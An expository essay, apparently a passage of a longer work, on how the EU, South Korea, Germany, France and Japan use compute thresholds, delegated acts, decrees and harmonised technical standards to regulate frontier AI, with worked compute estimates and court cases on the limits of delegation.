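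In February 2026, the European Commission's internal list of priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The list also lowered the priority of the criteria for designating models, as Bertuzzi (2026) also reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although tens of models were expected to pass it within months.

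The delay is partly political. An earlier LexisNexis article, citing the research institute Epoch AI, listed Large 2 from the French company Mistral among the first models above 10^25 FLOP, along with OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the Commission raises the threshold, it decides which companies escape the duties, so it can expect complaints whatever it does. Limited staff time may also matter, since the Commission has put off rules in other fields. A&L Goodbody's *European Commission de-prioritises the adoption of 115 Level 2 acts* describes a similar decision in financial services, where the Commission had 430 delegated and implementing acts to adopt.

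Where a statute sets no deadline, the Commission chooses when to act. Article 51(3) uses the word "shall", but only the Commission can start the procedure, and it makes the first judgement of what is "necessary". Another EU institution or a member state could in principle sue it for failing to act, but a fixed review date would be simpler. In a study for the Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend regular reviews, with ongoing assessment by regulators and expert groups.

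### South Korea's act and its decree

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024. The act is short on detail, and IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that it barely specifies which companies in the supply chain owe which duty. A presidential decree, called the enforcement decree, fills in scope and figures. Below the decree, the Ministry of Science and ICT issues notices and guidelines.

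The act has three tracks. Companies that offer generative AI (which produces text, images or other content) or "high-impact" AI must be open about it with users. High-impact AI means systems in sensitive fields such as energy, transport and finance. Operators of these systems must also explain results, plan for user protection, provide for human supervision and keep records, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported that when the law took effect, the government thought no domestic service counted as high-impact, though highly automated cars might later.

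The remaining track, Article 32, is aimed at frontier AI. It covers systems whose cumulative training compute reaches a level set by decree, and it requires their operators to manage risks across the systems' life cycle and submit the results to the ministry. The decree puts the level at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU figure. Asia Business Daily reported that when the ministry published its draft in September 2025, the government said no model anywhere met the standard but expected some soon. The newspaper traces the number to an American national security memorandum.

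Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft safety notice that combines a compute threshold, generally 10^26 FLOP, with further risk criteria. A company above the threshold could still fall outside the duty if its system did not meet the other criteria. In the EU, exceeding the compute threshold is enough unless the company persuades the Commission otherwise. The Korean draft is therefore more lenient toward developers and requires the ministry to prove more.

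The ministry had promised a draft decree by the end of June 2025 but published it, with 34 provisions, on 8 September, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. Explanatory sessions and consultations followed that month, as Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* announced. The act and decree took effect together on 22 January 2026, four and a half months after the first draft. Changing one figure in the decree could be quicker, though the ministry would normally still have to give 40 days' public notice, pass a legal review and obtain the approval of the cabinet and the president.

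### Calculating a model's training compute

A common estimate of the compute for the main phase of training is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. It performs about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter, for a total of about six.

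Take a model with 500 billion parameters (5×10^11) and a training text of 15 trillion tokens (1.5×10^13):

6 × 5×10^11 × 1.5×10^13 = 4.5×10^25 FLOP

This amount of training compute is 4.5 times the EU threshold and a little under half the Korean one. The model's developer would have to notify the Commission. Article 32 of the Korean act would not apply, but the Korean transparency rules might.

Officials can check the result using hardware figures, by multiplying the number of chips, their full speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the training time. If the company used 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 35% of full speed for 75 days (about 6.5 million seconds), the total would also be about 4.5×10^25 FLOP. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* discusses both methods and the difficulty of applying them to complex architectures.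 Some models, for example, send each token through only part of the network. If our model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, the first formula would give 4.5×10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold, although the advertised size would be the same.

Companies hold nearly all the figures used in either calculation. The hardware use measured by the second method at least leaves traces outside the company, in chip purchases, electricity use and cloud contracts. Undeclared training runs are much harder to find.

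### Why the measure ages

Training compute was a reasonable proxy for a model's ability when developers improved models mainly by making them bigger and training them on more text, but developers now have several other ways to improve them.

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". If the 500-billion-parameter model writes 5 trillion tokens for a student with 50 billion parameters, training the student takes 6 × 5×10^10 × 5×10^12, or 1.5×10^24 FLOP. The AI Act also counts compute used to generate synthetic training data, which adds about 5×10^24 FLOP, at two operations per teacher parameter for each token. The total of 6.5×10^24 is still under the EU threshold, unless regulators also count the teacher's own training, yet the student may come close to the teacher at many tasks. The Commission's guidelines partly cover this case. Technology's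 Legal Edge reports that, under the guidelines, a smaller variant of a model still counts as general-purpose if the larger one did. The basic duties would therefore apply to the student, but this does not by itself put it in the systemic risk category.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, also weakens the link between compute and ability. The same amount of compute can add much more skill here than in training on more text, so two models with equal totals may differ widely in ability. The EU's count includes reinforcement learning done before release, but the formula above omits it. If our developer used a further 6×10^25 FLOP for it, the total would be 1.05×10^26 and the model would cross the Korean threshold too.

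Neither threshold counts the compute a model uses when people run it. Many systems give better answers when they reason for longer, or when several copies work on a problem together. A model's abilities therefore depend partly on its operator's budget, which the regulator can't know when it classifies the model.

Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If the aim is to single out the most advanced models, as the AI Act's definition suggests, it has to rise as training runs grow. If the aim is to cover every model able to help with, for example, a biological weapon, it should fall, because developers need less compute each year to reach a given ability. Suppose the compute needed halves every year: an ability that took 4.5×10^25 FLOP in 2026 would take about 5.6×10^24 in 2029, which is below the present EU threshold. France and Germany's request makes sense under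 the first aim but would increase the danger under the second, because a model that was dangerous when it led the field is still dangerous after competitors overtake it.

### What capability tests would add

Tests measure what a model can do, regardless of how its developer trained it. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest combining a model's scores on benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming into a single measure. They set the weights with principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of scores that best captures the differences between existing models. A model that scored higher than a chosen reference model would count as having high-impact capabilities.

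A distilled model could not escape a benchmark threshold merely because its training used little compute. But benchmarks also become outdated. In 2025, leading models already scored close to the maximum on two of the proposed tests, HumanEval and MATH, so those tests no longer distinguish them well. General ability is also only a rough guide to danger, so a regulator worried about cyberattacks or pathogens would need separate tests for those. Scores also depend on how hard the testers try to bring out what the model can do.

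ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) would go further and remove compute from the Korean law. ITIF, an American think tank that usually favours light regulation of technology, calls compute an unreliable predictor of risk. It wants the country's AI Safety Research Institute to test models after deployment in high-impact sectors, monitor failures and publish the findings. Such testing would help find faults in hospitals or banks, but it would start too late for frontier AI, because developers can lose control of a model or have its weights stolen before release.

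A company knows how much compute it will use before training begins, which is a great advantage of compute thresholds. They seem best used as an early trigger that obliges the developer to notify the authority and secure the weights, while tests then determine which further duties apply. The EU could come close to this without a new statute, since Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission add benchmarks and indicators by delegated act. South Korea's statute makes cumulative compute the trigger, so the decree can change the threshold, but a trigger based on capability alone would require an amendment.

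### Where a new statute is still necessary

The Commission can change the threshold, the accompanying benchmarks and the criteria for designation. It can also revise some other lists in the AI Act, including the list of high-risk uses. It can't use these powers to create new duties for developers, such as getting a licence before training a model or pausing when a test goes badly.

The AI Act gave the Commission no power to add to its list of banned practices. When EU legislators wanted to ban AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent or depict the sexual abuse of children, they had to amend the Act through the Digital Omnibus. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

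An enabling clause can go further if the legislature defines what the new rules must contain. The same statute requires the Commission to add safety requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's machinery regulation by delegated act. Those requirements must reflect ones already in the AI Act, and the Parliament and the Council have two months to object, which can be extended by two more. Legislators could write a similar clause for frontier models, such as one letting the Commission specify security measures against the theft of weights. They would first have to agree on the principle and the scope of the power.

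South Korean lawmakers have reached the same limit with their decree. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) reports that nine bills to amend the AI Basic Act were introduced between 22 June and 3 August 2026. The 3 August bill, from Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and nine colleagues, would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Its sponsors argue that the law has only general rules on high-impact AI and lacks a separate system for high-risk models and the cyber threats they pose. That understates Article 32, which imposes safety duties on the largest models. The bill would still fill a real gap, though. The decree can lower the threshold for everyone, but it can't give the ministry the Commission's power to single out one dangerous model below it.

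Another of the nine bills, from Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party and 11 colleagues, concerns AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Companies would have to set the limits of an agent's authority in advance and manage the security risks of connecting it to outside systems. No threshold in the decree could create that duty either. The Assembly has amended the act quickly when the subject was uncontroversial. According to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026), amendments on public purchasing of AI and support for vulnerable users took effect on 21 July 2026, six months after the act itself. By 7 August, seven of the nine new bills had gone to committee, and the other two were open for public comment.

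## What a legislature may not delegate

Some of the limits described so far come only from the wording of an enabling clause, so a legislature can remove them by writing a broader one. Others come from a constitution or, in the EU, from the treaties, and no ordinary statute can remove them. Lawyers call the questions that a legislature must decide itself "essential matters".

Courts enforce these limits in two ways. They can strike down an enabling clause that is too vague, which also removes the basis for any rules made under it and returns the whole subject to parliament. Or they can uphold the clause and strike down only a rule that goes further than it allows, in which case the ministry can issue a narrower rule.

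### Germany's Article 80

Article 80 of the German Basic Law, adopted in 1949, allows a statute to authorise the federal government, a minister or the state governments to issue ordinances. The statute must specify the content, purpose and scope of that power clearly enough that a reader can tell what an ordinance may do. The article's drafters had in mind the Enabling Act of 1933, by which parliament handed its law-making power to Hitler's government.

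The Federal Constitutional Court added the doctrine of essential matters, mostly in the 1970s, which requires parliament itself to settle whatever seriously affects fundamental rights. *Guiding principles on the decision of the First Senate* (2021), an unofficial translation of an order on climate policy, explains that under this doctrine, the more serious the effects on people, the more precise an enabling clause under Article 80 must be. The court accepts that a subject's complexity can reduce what parliament has to settle.

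In that climate case the court applied the doctrine strictly. The Climate Change Act of 2019 set yearly emission limits up to 2030 and required the federal government to set later ones by ordinance. The later limits had to fall each year, but the act did not specify when or by how much. The court held that parliament must either fix the amounts or give the government criteria for calculating them. The act gave the Bundestag, the lower house, a vote on the finished ordinance. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), such a vote cannot replace the legislative procedure, because the public debate in that procedure is the reason for requiring a statute.

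The judges found that the Kalkar argument for leaving room for new knowledge did not apply, because the law had to set a direction early enough for companies and households to plan. For AI, this suggests that a ministry could update the required safety tests as research advances. But if Germany capped the total compute that companies may use for training, parliament would probably have to set the size of the cap, because it would ration a freedom much as the emission limits did.

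The ruling did not cause much delay. The court published it on 29 April 2021, and the Bundestag passed new targets eight weeks later.

### The French lists

The French constitution of 1958 divides subjects between parliament and government. Article 34 lists those that need a statute, including the basic guarantees of civil liberties, serious crimes and their penalties, taxes, and the fundamental principles of property and commercial law. Article 37 leaves everything else to the government, which can regulate it by decree without any enabling clause.

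Article 38 of the French Constitution lets parliament authorize the government, for a limited time, to change statutes by *ordonnance* on matters that Article 34 reserves to parliament. These *ordonnances* lapse if the government does not present a bill to ratify them by a set date. The government used this procedure in 2016 to rewrite the law of contract in the Civil Code. With a cooperative parliament, it could change AI law quickly in the same way.

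Parliament may not give up its competence in any other way. The Constitutional Council strikes down statutes that let the executive decide something Article 34 assigns to parliament, a fault known as *incompétence négative*. Since 2010 a party to a lawsuit can raise this fault against a statute already in force, but only if it affects a constitutional right or freedom.

### "Essential elements" in the EU

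Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows delegated acts only on the "non-essential elements" of a law. The law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. These requirements are close to the German formula, with duration added.

The EU's Court of Justice explained what counts as essential in a 2012 case about sea patrols. The Council had used a delegated power to adopt rules that let border guards stop ships, arrest people on board and take them elsewhere. The court annulled the rules because such choices require weighing conflicting political interests and interfere with fundamental rights so much that the EU legislature has to make them.

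Political controversy alone does not seem to prevent a legislature from delegating a question. The EU's Taxonomy Regulation defines which investments count as environmentally sustainable and leaves the technical criteria to the Commission. In 2022 the Commission used this power to include some nuclear and gas activities, and Austria sued. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, dismissed the case in September 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Austria’s action against the inclusion of nuclear energy and fossil gas* (2025), the Commission stayed within its delegated powers. The law firm Proskauer summarises the ruling as holding that the technical criteria are not essential elements. EREF, which represents renewable energy producers, objected in *EU Court ruling on Taxonomy sets dangerous precedent for sustainable finance* (2025) that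 the ruling damages democratic lawmaking by giving the Commission so much leeway on sensitive questions.

The objection has some force, since few topics divide member states more than nuclear power. But a sustainability label does not prohibit anything, whereas the sea patrol rules allowed arrests. How far a measure restricts people's rights is probably a better guide to what EU judges will call essential than how much governments disagree over it.

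### Meroni and the EU agencies

Article 290 concerns powers that EU legislators give to the Commission. A separate line of cases limits the powers of other EU bodies. In Meroni (1958), an Italian steel company challenged the way two private-law bodies ran a price scheme for scrap metal on behalf of the High Authority, the Commission's predecessor. The Court of Justice ruled that the High Authority could delegate only clearly defined executive powers whose use a court can check against objective criteria, and not wide discretion to make economic policy. In Romano (1981), the court added that the Council could not empower an administrative body to adopt acts with the force of law.

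The 2014 short-selling case tested these limits on a modern agency. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) may restrict short selling, a way of betting that prices will fall. It may do so only if there is a threat to the integrity of markets or the stability of the financial system, and national authorities have failed or been unable to deal with it (Stanley, *Super-agencies and the regulation of financial markets*). The United Kingdom argued that these conditions still left ESMA too much discretion. According to European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU* (2014), the court's adviser had warned of agencies becoming "uncontrollable centres of arbitrary power".

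In *The power of the European Securities and Markets Authority* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the agency's power, finding that conditions and criteria sufficiently limited its discretion. *Assessment of the Judgment of the European Court of Justice* (Repasi, 2014) quotes the central finding that the powers are "precisely delineated and amenable to judicial review".

*Eroding Meroni* (Simoncini, 2025) argues that this judgment and the later Banco Popular cases have weakened the doctrine. In June 2017 the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, ordered the transfer of Banco Popular, Spain's sixth-largest banking group, to Banco Santander for one euro. The Commission approved the decision less than an hour later. Formally, the Commission made the discretionary choice, as Meroni requires, but an hour is not long enough to re-examine the rescue of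 a large bank. The Board has since reported a further ruling that it needs no other institution's endorsement to decide against rescuing a failing bank.

Meroni does not restrict the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. It would matter if the EU moved the supervision of frontier AI to an independent agency, as some advocates of stronger technical expertise might want. The short-selling judgment suggests that such an agency could even ban a model in an emergency if the statute described the danger and the conditions for a ban precisely enough. Those conditions are harder to describe for loss of control of an AI than for a market panic, where regulators can rely on prices and long experience.

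### South Korea and Japan

Article 75 of the South Korean constitution lets the president issue decrees on matters that an act delegates "with the scope specifically defined", and on matters necessary to enforce acts. The Constitutional Court asks whether a person could foresee the outline of the decree from the act as a whole. It requires more precision for penalties and taxes, and less for subjects that vary widely or change often. It has also adopted a version of the German doctrine, holding in 1999 that the National Assembly could not leave the public broadcaster KBS to set the television licence fee, because the amount was an essential matter.

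Japan's constitution makes the Diet, the parliament, the only law-making body and bars cabinet orders from creating penalties unless a statute authorizes them. Scholars derive from this a ban on "blank delegation", meaning a clause that hands over a subject without guidance. The ban is weak in practice, since the Supreme Court appears never to have struck down a clause as blank. In 1974 it accepted a statute that let a personnel agency define which political activities would be crimes for civil servants. The court has struck down orders that exceeded the authority their statutes gave, and the best-known recent example concerns a ban on selling medicines online.

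### The online medicines case

Japan's Diet amended the Pharmaceutical Affairs Act in 2006 to sort non-prescription medicines into three classes by risk. Class 1, the riskiest, made up about 4% of sales in 2007, class 2 about 63% and class 3 about 33%. The act required shops to have a pharmacist or another qualified seller handle sales. It also set out duties to inform customers, "as provided by ministerial ordinance", but did not mention the internet.

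For years the health ministry had sent notices asking local governments to steer shops toward selling medicines in person, but the old act did not ban remote sales, and by about 2006 many companies were selling medicines online. An advisory panel with no online sellers among its members recommended in-person sales as the general rule, and officials told the Diet that caution was needed with the internet. In 2008 the ministry drafted an ordinance that allowed mail-order and online sales only for class 3 medicines. Of the 2,353 public comments on this point, 2,303 wanted wider online sales. The ministry went ahead, and the rules took effect on 1 June 2009.

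Two online sellers sued, and the Tokyo District Court dismissed their claim in 2010. The Tokyo High Court accepted it on 26 April 2012, and the Supreme Court upheld that ruling 4–0 on 11 January 2013. 渡邊, in *医薬品ネット販売の権利確認等請求事件*, analyses the High Court ruling as a case on the limits of delegated orders.

In *医薬品ネット販売の権利確認等請求事件* (2013), the Supreme Court of Japan held that an ordinance was void to the extent that it banned online sales of class 1 and 2 medicines. The court accepted that such rules depend heavily on the minister's medical expertise. But the ban seriously restricted the freedom to do business of companies whose trade had been lawful, and opinion was divided even inside the government. The statute, read in light of the debates in the Diet, therefore had to authorize the ban clearly, and the further the ban went, the clearer the authorization had to be. No provision required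 sales or advice to take place face to face. Although officials had voiced doubts about online sales, the court could not conclude that the Diet had meant to ban them for those two classes.

The Supreme Court would probably have upheld the ban on online drug sales if the 2006 bill had contained one more sentence. *医薬品ネット販売訴訟最高裁判決の射程範囲について* (石下, 2013), a lawyer's memo, stresses that the ruling was narrow. The court did not rule on a narrower ordinance, such as one covering only class 1 drugs, and it did not say that a ban in the statute itself would be unconstitutional.

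The Diet passed new rules on 5 December 2013, effective 12 June 2014. They allowed online sales of most non-prescription medicines, but the act itself now required face-to-face sales for a small group, mainly newly approved products. An online seller challenged that requirement too and lost in 2021. In the Supreme Court of Japan's *Case seeking injunction against designation of pharmaceuticals requiring guidance*, the judges deferred to the legislature's assessment and noted that the rule covered less than 1% of the market.

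Although the ban was void, it governed the market for more than three and a half years. A company that thinks an AI rule exceeds its enabling clause may have to obey the rule for that long or risk the penalty.

### Three hypothetical AI measures

Suppose each system already has a statute that puts safety duties on developers of models above a compute threshold, and the executive wants to go further. This is hypothetical for Germany and France, because the EU's AI Act leaves them little room for national rules on general-purpose models, and for Japan, because its 2025 AI act has no compute threshold.

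| System | Lower the compute threshold | Require a licence before training | Order one model off the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Ordinance, if the statute sets purpose and limits | Statute | Statute, except against a concrete danger |
| France | Decree | Statute, though a weak version by decree is arguable | Statute, except briefly in exceptional circumstances |
| EU | Delegated act | Statute (EU regulation) | Commission decision under the AI Act |
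| South Korea | Presidential decree | Statute | Ministerial order if the developer breached the act, otherwise statute |
| Japan | Cabinet order or ministerial ordinance, if the statute clearly allows it | Statute | Statute |

Even lowering a threshold, the easiest of these measures, has limits. If South Korea cut its threshold from 10^26 to 10^23 FLOP, the safety duties would reach a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, which a university might build. Its developer could argue that nobody could have foreseen this from an article about the largest systems. The limits also depend on the duties attached to the threshold. The exact figure is a technical detail if crossing it only obliges a company to notify the authority. But if a company needs permission to train above it, the figure determines who may do the work, and a German court would probably want parliament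 to set it or to set a range, such as 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP, within which the ministry may move it.

A licensing requirement prohibits an otherwise lawful activity until an official approves it. Because it restricts the freedom to do business, and possibly the freedom of research, it needs a basis in statute. So do the serious penalties it needs to be effective. The medicines judgment shows why an existing information duty would not be enough. If a statute required developers to submit safety information "as provided by ministerial ordinance", a ministry could not use that duty to require licences, just as the Japanese ministry could not use a duty to advise customers to impose a face-to-face rule. Nor could the EU legislature let the Commission introduce licences "where necessary", because the decision to require them would itself be an essential element. Once a statute has created the licence,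 the executive can set the required tests and security measures.

France is the doubtful case, because its government might try to require a licence for training AI models by decree, without a statute. It could argue by analogy from a 1919 decision, in which the Conseil d'État held that the president could create the driving licence this way under a general power to protect public order. That power now belongs to the prime minister. But a decree can punish a first breach only as a petty offence, with a maximum fine of €1,500, or €7,500 for a company, which is negligible for a frontier developer.

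An order against a single model is not a general rule, so the issue is whether a statute gives some authority the power to make it. The AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a provider that refuses. South Korea's minister can order a company to stop or correct a breach of the AI Basic Act, but that power would not help against a dangerous model whose developer had followed every rule. German police law has general clauses that let authorities act against concrete dangers, but lawyers disagree about how long authorities can rely on them for a recurring problem.

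During riots in New Caledonia in May 2024, the French prime minister blocked TikTok there without a statute specifically authorizing it. The Conseil d'État annulled the block in April 2025 because he had imposed it indefinitely without first trying milder measures. It accepted, however, that exceptional circumstances can justify a temporary block until the authorities find an alternative. That reasoning would allow a government to suspend access to an AI model during an attack, but not to keep it off the market permanently.

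### Legitimacy and informal pressure

The democratic case for these limits is that passing a statute requires public debate. The German climate order points to transparency and the opposition's role in parliament. Ministries also consult, but they can ignore the result, as the Japanese ministry did with 98% of the comments it received. Those comments don't measure public opinion, and the online sellers had every reason to mobilise their customers. Still, when the Diet had to decide the question itself, it chose a far narrower restriction, which survived in court. Companies also benefit from knowing the rules in advance. *Between Regulatory Fixity and Flexibility in the EU AI Act* (Larsson, Hildén and Söderlund, 2024) accepts that the act needs delegated acts and standards but warns that these make the law less predictable.

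Critics reply that a government without a legal power may still pursue its aim by pressing companies informally. In 1985 South Korea's finance ministry had a bank break up Kukje, one of the country's largest conglomerates, although no statute allowed this. The Constitutional Court declared the intervention unconstitutional in 1993, long after other companies had taken over the group's businesses. Courts find such pressure hard to review because there is often no formal decision to challenge. Japanese law treats administrative guidance as voluntary, and judges usually refuse to hear suits against it. In 2005 the Supreme Court made an exception for a planned hospital that would almost certainly have been excluded from the health insurance system if it had ignored a recommendation.

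The medicines case only partly supports this objection. On the day the ministry lost, its minister asked sellers to act cautiously until new rules were ready, in 厚生労働省's *医薬品のインターネット販売訴訟（最高裁判決）に対する談話* (2013). This was informal pressure filling a legal gap, but the ministry's earlier notices had failed to stop online sales. Pressure works when officials control something else that the company needs. AI developers need building permits, grid connections and often government contracts, so they would find a quiet request harder to ignore than the medicine sellers did. Broad delegation would not remove this leverage and might add to it, since officials with wide discretion have more to threaten companies with. The government in the Kukje case was authoritarian, and no delegation doctrine would have restrained it.

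The objection seems strongest for emergencies, when a government that has just learned of a dangerous model will act whether or not it has the legal power. A legislature can prepare by granting a narrow emergency power in advance. ESMA's restrictions on short selling, for instance, expire after three months unless the agency renews them, and companies can challenge them in court. A similar clause for frontier models would need to define the danger that triggers it, and a legislature could write that definition before the first emergency.

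## Technical standards in place of detailed law

The Meroni judgment limited what private bodies may decide on behalf of the EU's executive. Private standards bodies nevertheless write much of the technical detail behind EU product law, and the AI Act relies on them too. The usual justification is that the standards are voluntary. A company may meet the legal requirements in another way, but it must then prove that it has.

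The EU has used technical standards in place of detailed law since 1985. A law sets general requirements, for example that a high-risk AI system must be appropriately accurate, and standards bodies specify what a company should do or measure to meet them. When methods improve, these bodies can revise the standards without a parliamentary vote.

### One standard's route into law

The European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, write the standards for the AI Act. Both are private bodies whose members are national standards organisations, such as Germany's DIN. In June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the act, they set up a joint committee on AI called JTC 21.

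The first of its standards to complete the process is EN 18286, on quality management. It covers a provider's procedures for developing, documenting and maintaining high-risk AI, the act's category for systems in fields such as hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents the standard mainly as a way to show compliance with Article 17 of the act, which requires such procedures.

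The process starts with a formal request from the Commission. It sent one in May 2023, more than a year before the act entered into force, and replaced it with an updated version in June 2025. A JTC 21 working group led by Small Business Standards, an association that represents smaller firms, drafted EN 18286. Commission officials attend the committee's meetings and explain the law, but they can't vote and don't draft. The Commission described this role in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. About a dozen officials had reviewed all the draft AI standards in February 2025 and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

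The Commission also considered reusing ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, because this would have saved years. It rejected the standard for this purpose because the standard's idea of risk and its aims differ from those of the act.

Once the committee finishes a draft, the national bodies publish it for comment, and anyone may respond through them. Prickett's *First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime* reports that CEN and CENELEC circulated the draft of EN 18286 in autumn 2025 and announced measures on 30 October to speed up its completion. In Germany, DIN (2026) took comments until 20 April 2026. The national bodies then held a formal vote, which closed on 11 June, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

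The Commission next decides whether to accept the standard, using a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The standard must leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests must be reproducible, and it should not contain interpretations of the law. Its requirements should cover the product, not the company's competence or resources. That last criterion suits toys or lifts better than AI, since Article 17 regulates how the company works.

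If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The text becomes a harmonised standard with legal effect only on that publication. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the adoption of EN 18286 to 12 July and its citation in the Journal to 14 October 2026. A company that bought the standard in August could follow it but could not yet rely on it against a regulator. After citation, a member state or the European Parliament can object that the standard falls short of the law, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the reference.

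### The presumption of conformity

Under the presumption of conformity, authorities must presume that a company following a cited standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and the act requires "appropriate" accuracy but gives no figure. Without a standard, the company has to choose its own tests and error limits and defend them to an inspector who may disagree. If there is a cited standard, the company can run the prescribed tests and keep the results. The inspector can still find a violation, but has to show why the system fails the law despite passing the tests.

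For some systems, whether a company follows the standards also determines who checks the product. A company that sells a high-risk biometric identification system may assess its own product if it has fully applied harmonised standards. Otherwise an independent assessor must do so.

The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so a company that follows EN 18286 has shown that it has suitable procedures, but not that its software treats applicants fairly. The standards for risk management, data and cybersecurity were still in preparation in October 2026.

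The presumption also changes how an open-ended term works. Under the Kalkar formula, a company's duty grew as soon as scientific knowledge did, but a company that follows a harmonised standard can keep to the cited text until the standards bodies revise it and the Commission cites the new version, unless an authority is willing to contest the old one. Benda's complaint that expert rulebooks can freeze the state of the art applies with more force to harmonised standards, because EU law gives companies a formal advantage for following them.

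### Common specifications, the fallback

If standards arrive late or turn out badly, Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write its own substitute, called common specifications, by implementing act. It may do so if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, ignore fundamental rights or deliver something that does not match the request. The Official Journal must also contain no suitable standard, with none likely to appear there within a reasonable time.

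Common specifications give companies the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards do. They are harder to ignore than a standard, because a company that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal the overlapping specifications.

By autumn 2025 the standards bodies had missed their deadlines, so the Commission could have argued that the conditions were met. Instead, it told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay but had no plans for common specifications and might fill the gaps with guidance. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. The Commission values the industry consensus behind standards, and it might also have struggled to write the specifications quickly, since it depends on the same small pool of experts as the standards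 bodies. Its position gave those bodies little reason to fear that it would take over their work.

### How late standards led to a new statute

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk AI |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the first deadline |
| August 2025 | They miss the extended deadline |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus on AI |
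| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission cites the first standard, EN 18286 |
| 2 December 2027 | New start date for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring (previously 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | New start date for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as lifts (previously 2 August 2027) |

The duties would have applied in August 2026 even without the standards, and companies could have tried to comply with the text of the law alone. Governments evidently thought this too much to ask. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the duties for high-risk AI by 16 months or a year. According to its preamble, late standards and late preparations by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

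The European Parliament adopted its position on the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June, according to a footnote in the regulation's official text. Parliament's timeline instead gives 29 May as the adoption date, which is probably a slip. The regulation was signed on 8 July, the Official Journal published it on 24 July, and the amendments took effect three days later.

The AI Act's reliance on technical standards is the clearest case so far of a method that was meant to avoid new statutes but led to one. The legislature wrote fixed dates into the Act, but those dates depended on work by private committees it could not direct. When the committees fell behind, only another statute could move the dates. A clause letting the Commission postpone them by delegated act, within a limit, would probably have made that statute unnecessary.

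The Commission had proposed that the duties start once standards or other support became available. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. Companies can plan around a fixed date, and a floating one would have given the companies represented in the drafting committee a reason to work slowly. With fixed dates, however, standards could again be late in 2027. EN 18286 took nearly a year to get from public draft to citation in the Official Journal. At that pace, any other standard would have to be out for comment by the end of 2026 to be cited before the duties start, and companies would still have no time to adapt.

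Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Omnibus only bought time and left in place what she sees as excessive demands on high-risk AI. She is right that it did not remove the cause of the delay, but the missing standards did need more time. Later, in October 2026, the Commission proposed changes to the standards system to speed up standard-setting and give smaller companies more say (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026).

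### Are harmonised standards part of EU law?

The Irish Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether it could interpret the harmonised standard for a type of crushed rock, given that a private body had written it. James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre in Dublin on such rock from Irish Asphalt. The rock contained pyrite, which swelled, lifting the floors and cracking the building.

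On 27 October 2016 the Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret the standard, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Official Journal has published its reference. The judges relied on the Commission's control over the process, since it requested the standard, carried out "detailed monitoring" of the drafting and checked the final text. They added that the standard did not bind the Irish courts deciding whether the rock was good enough under the contract. A company that follows a standard can therefore still lose a private lawsuit.

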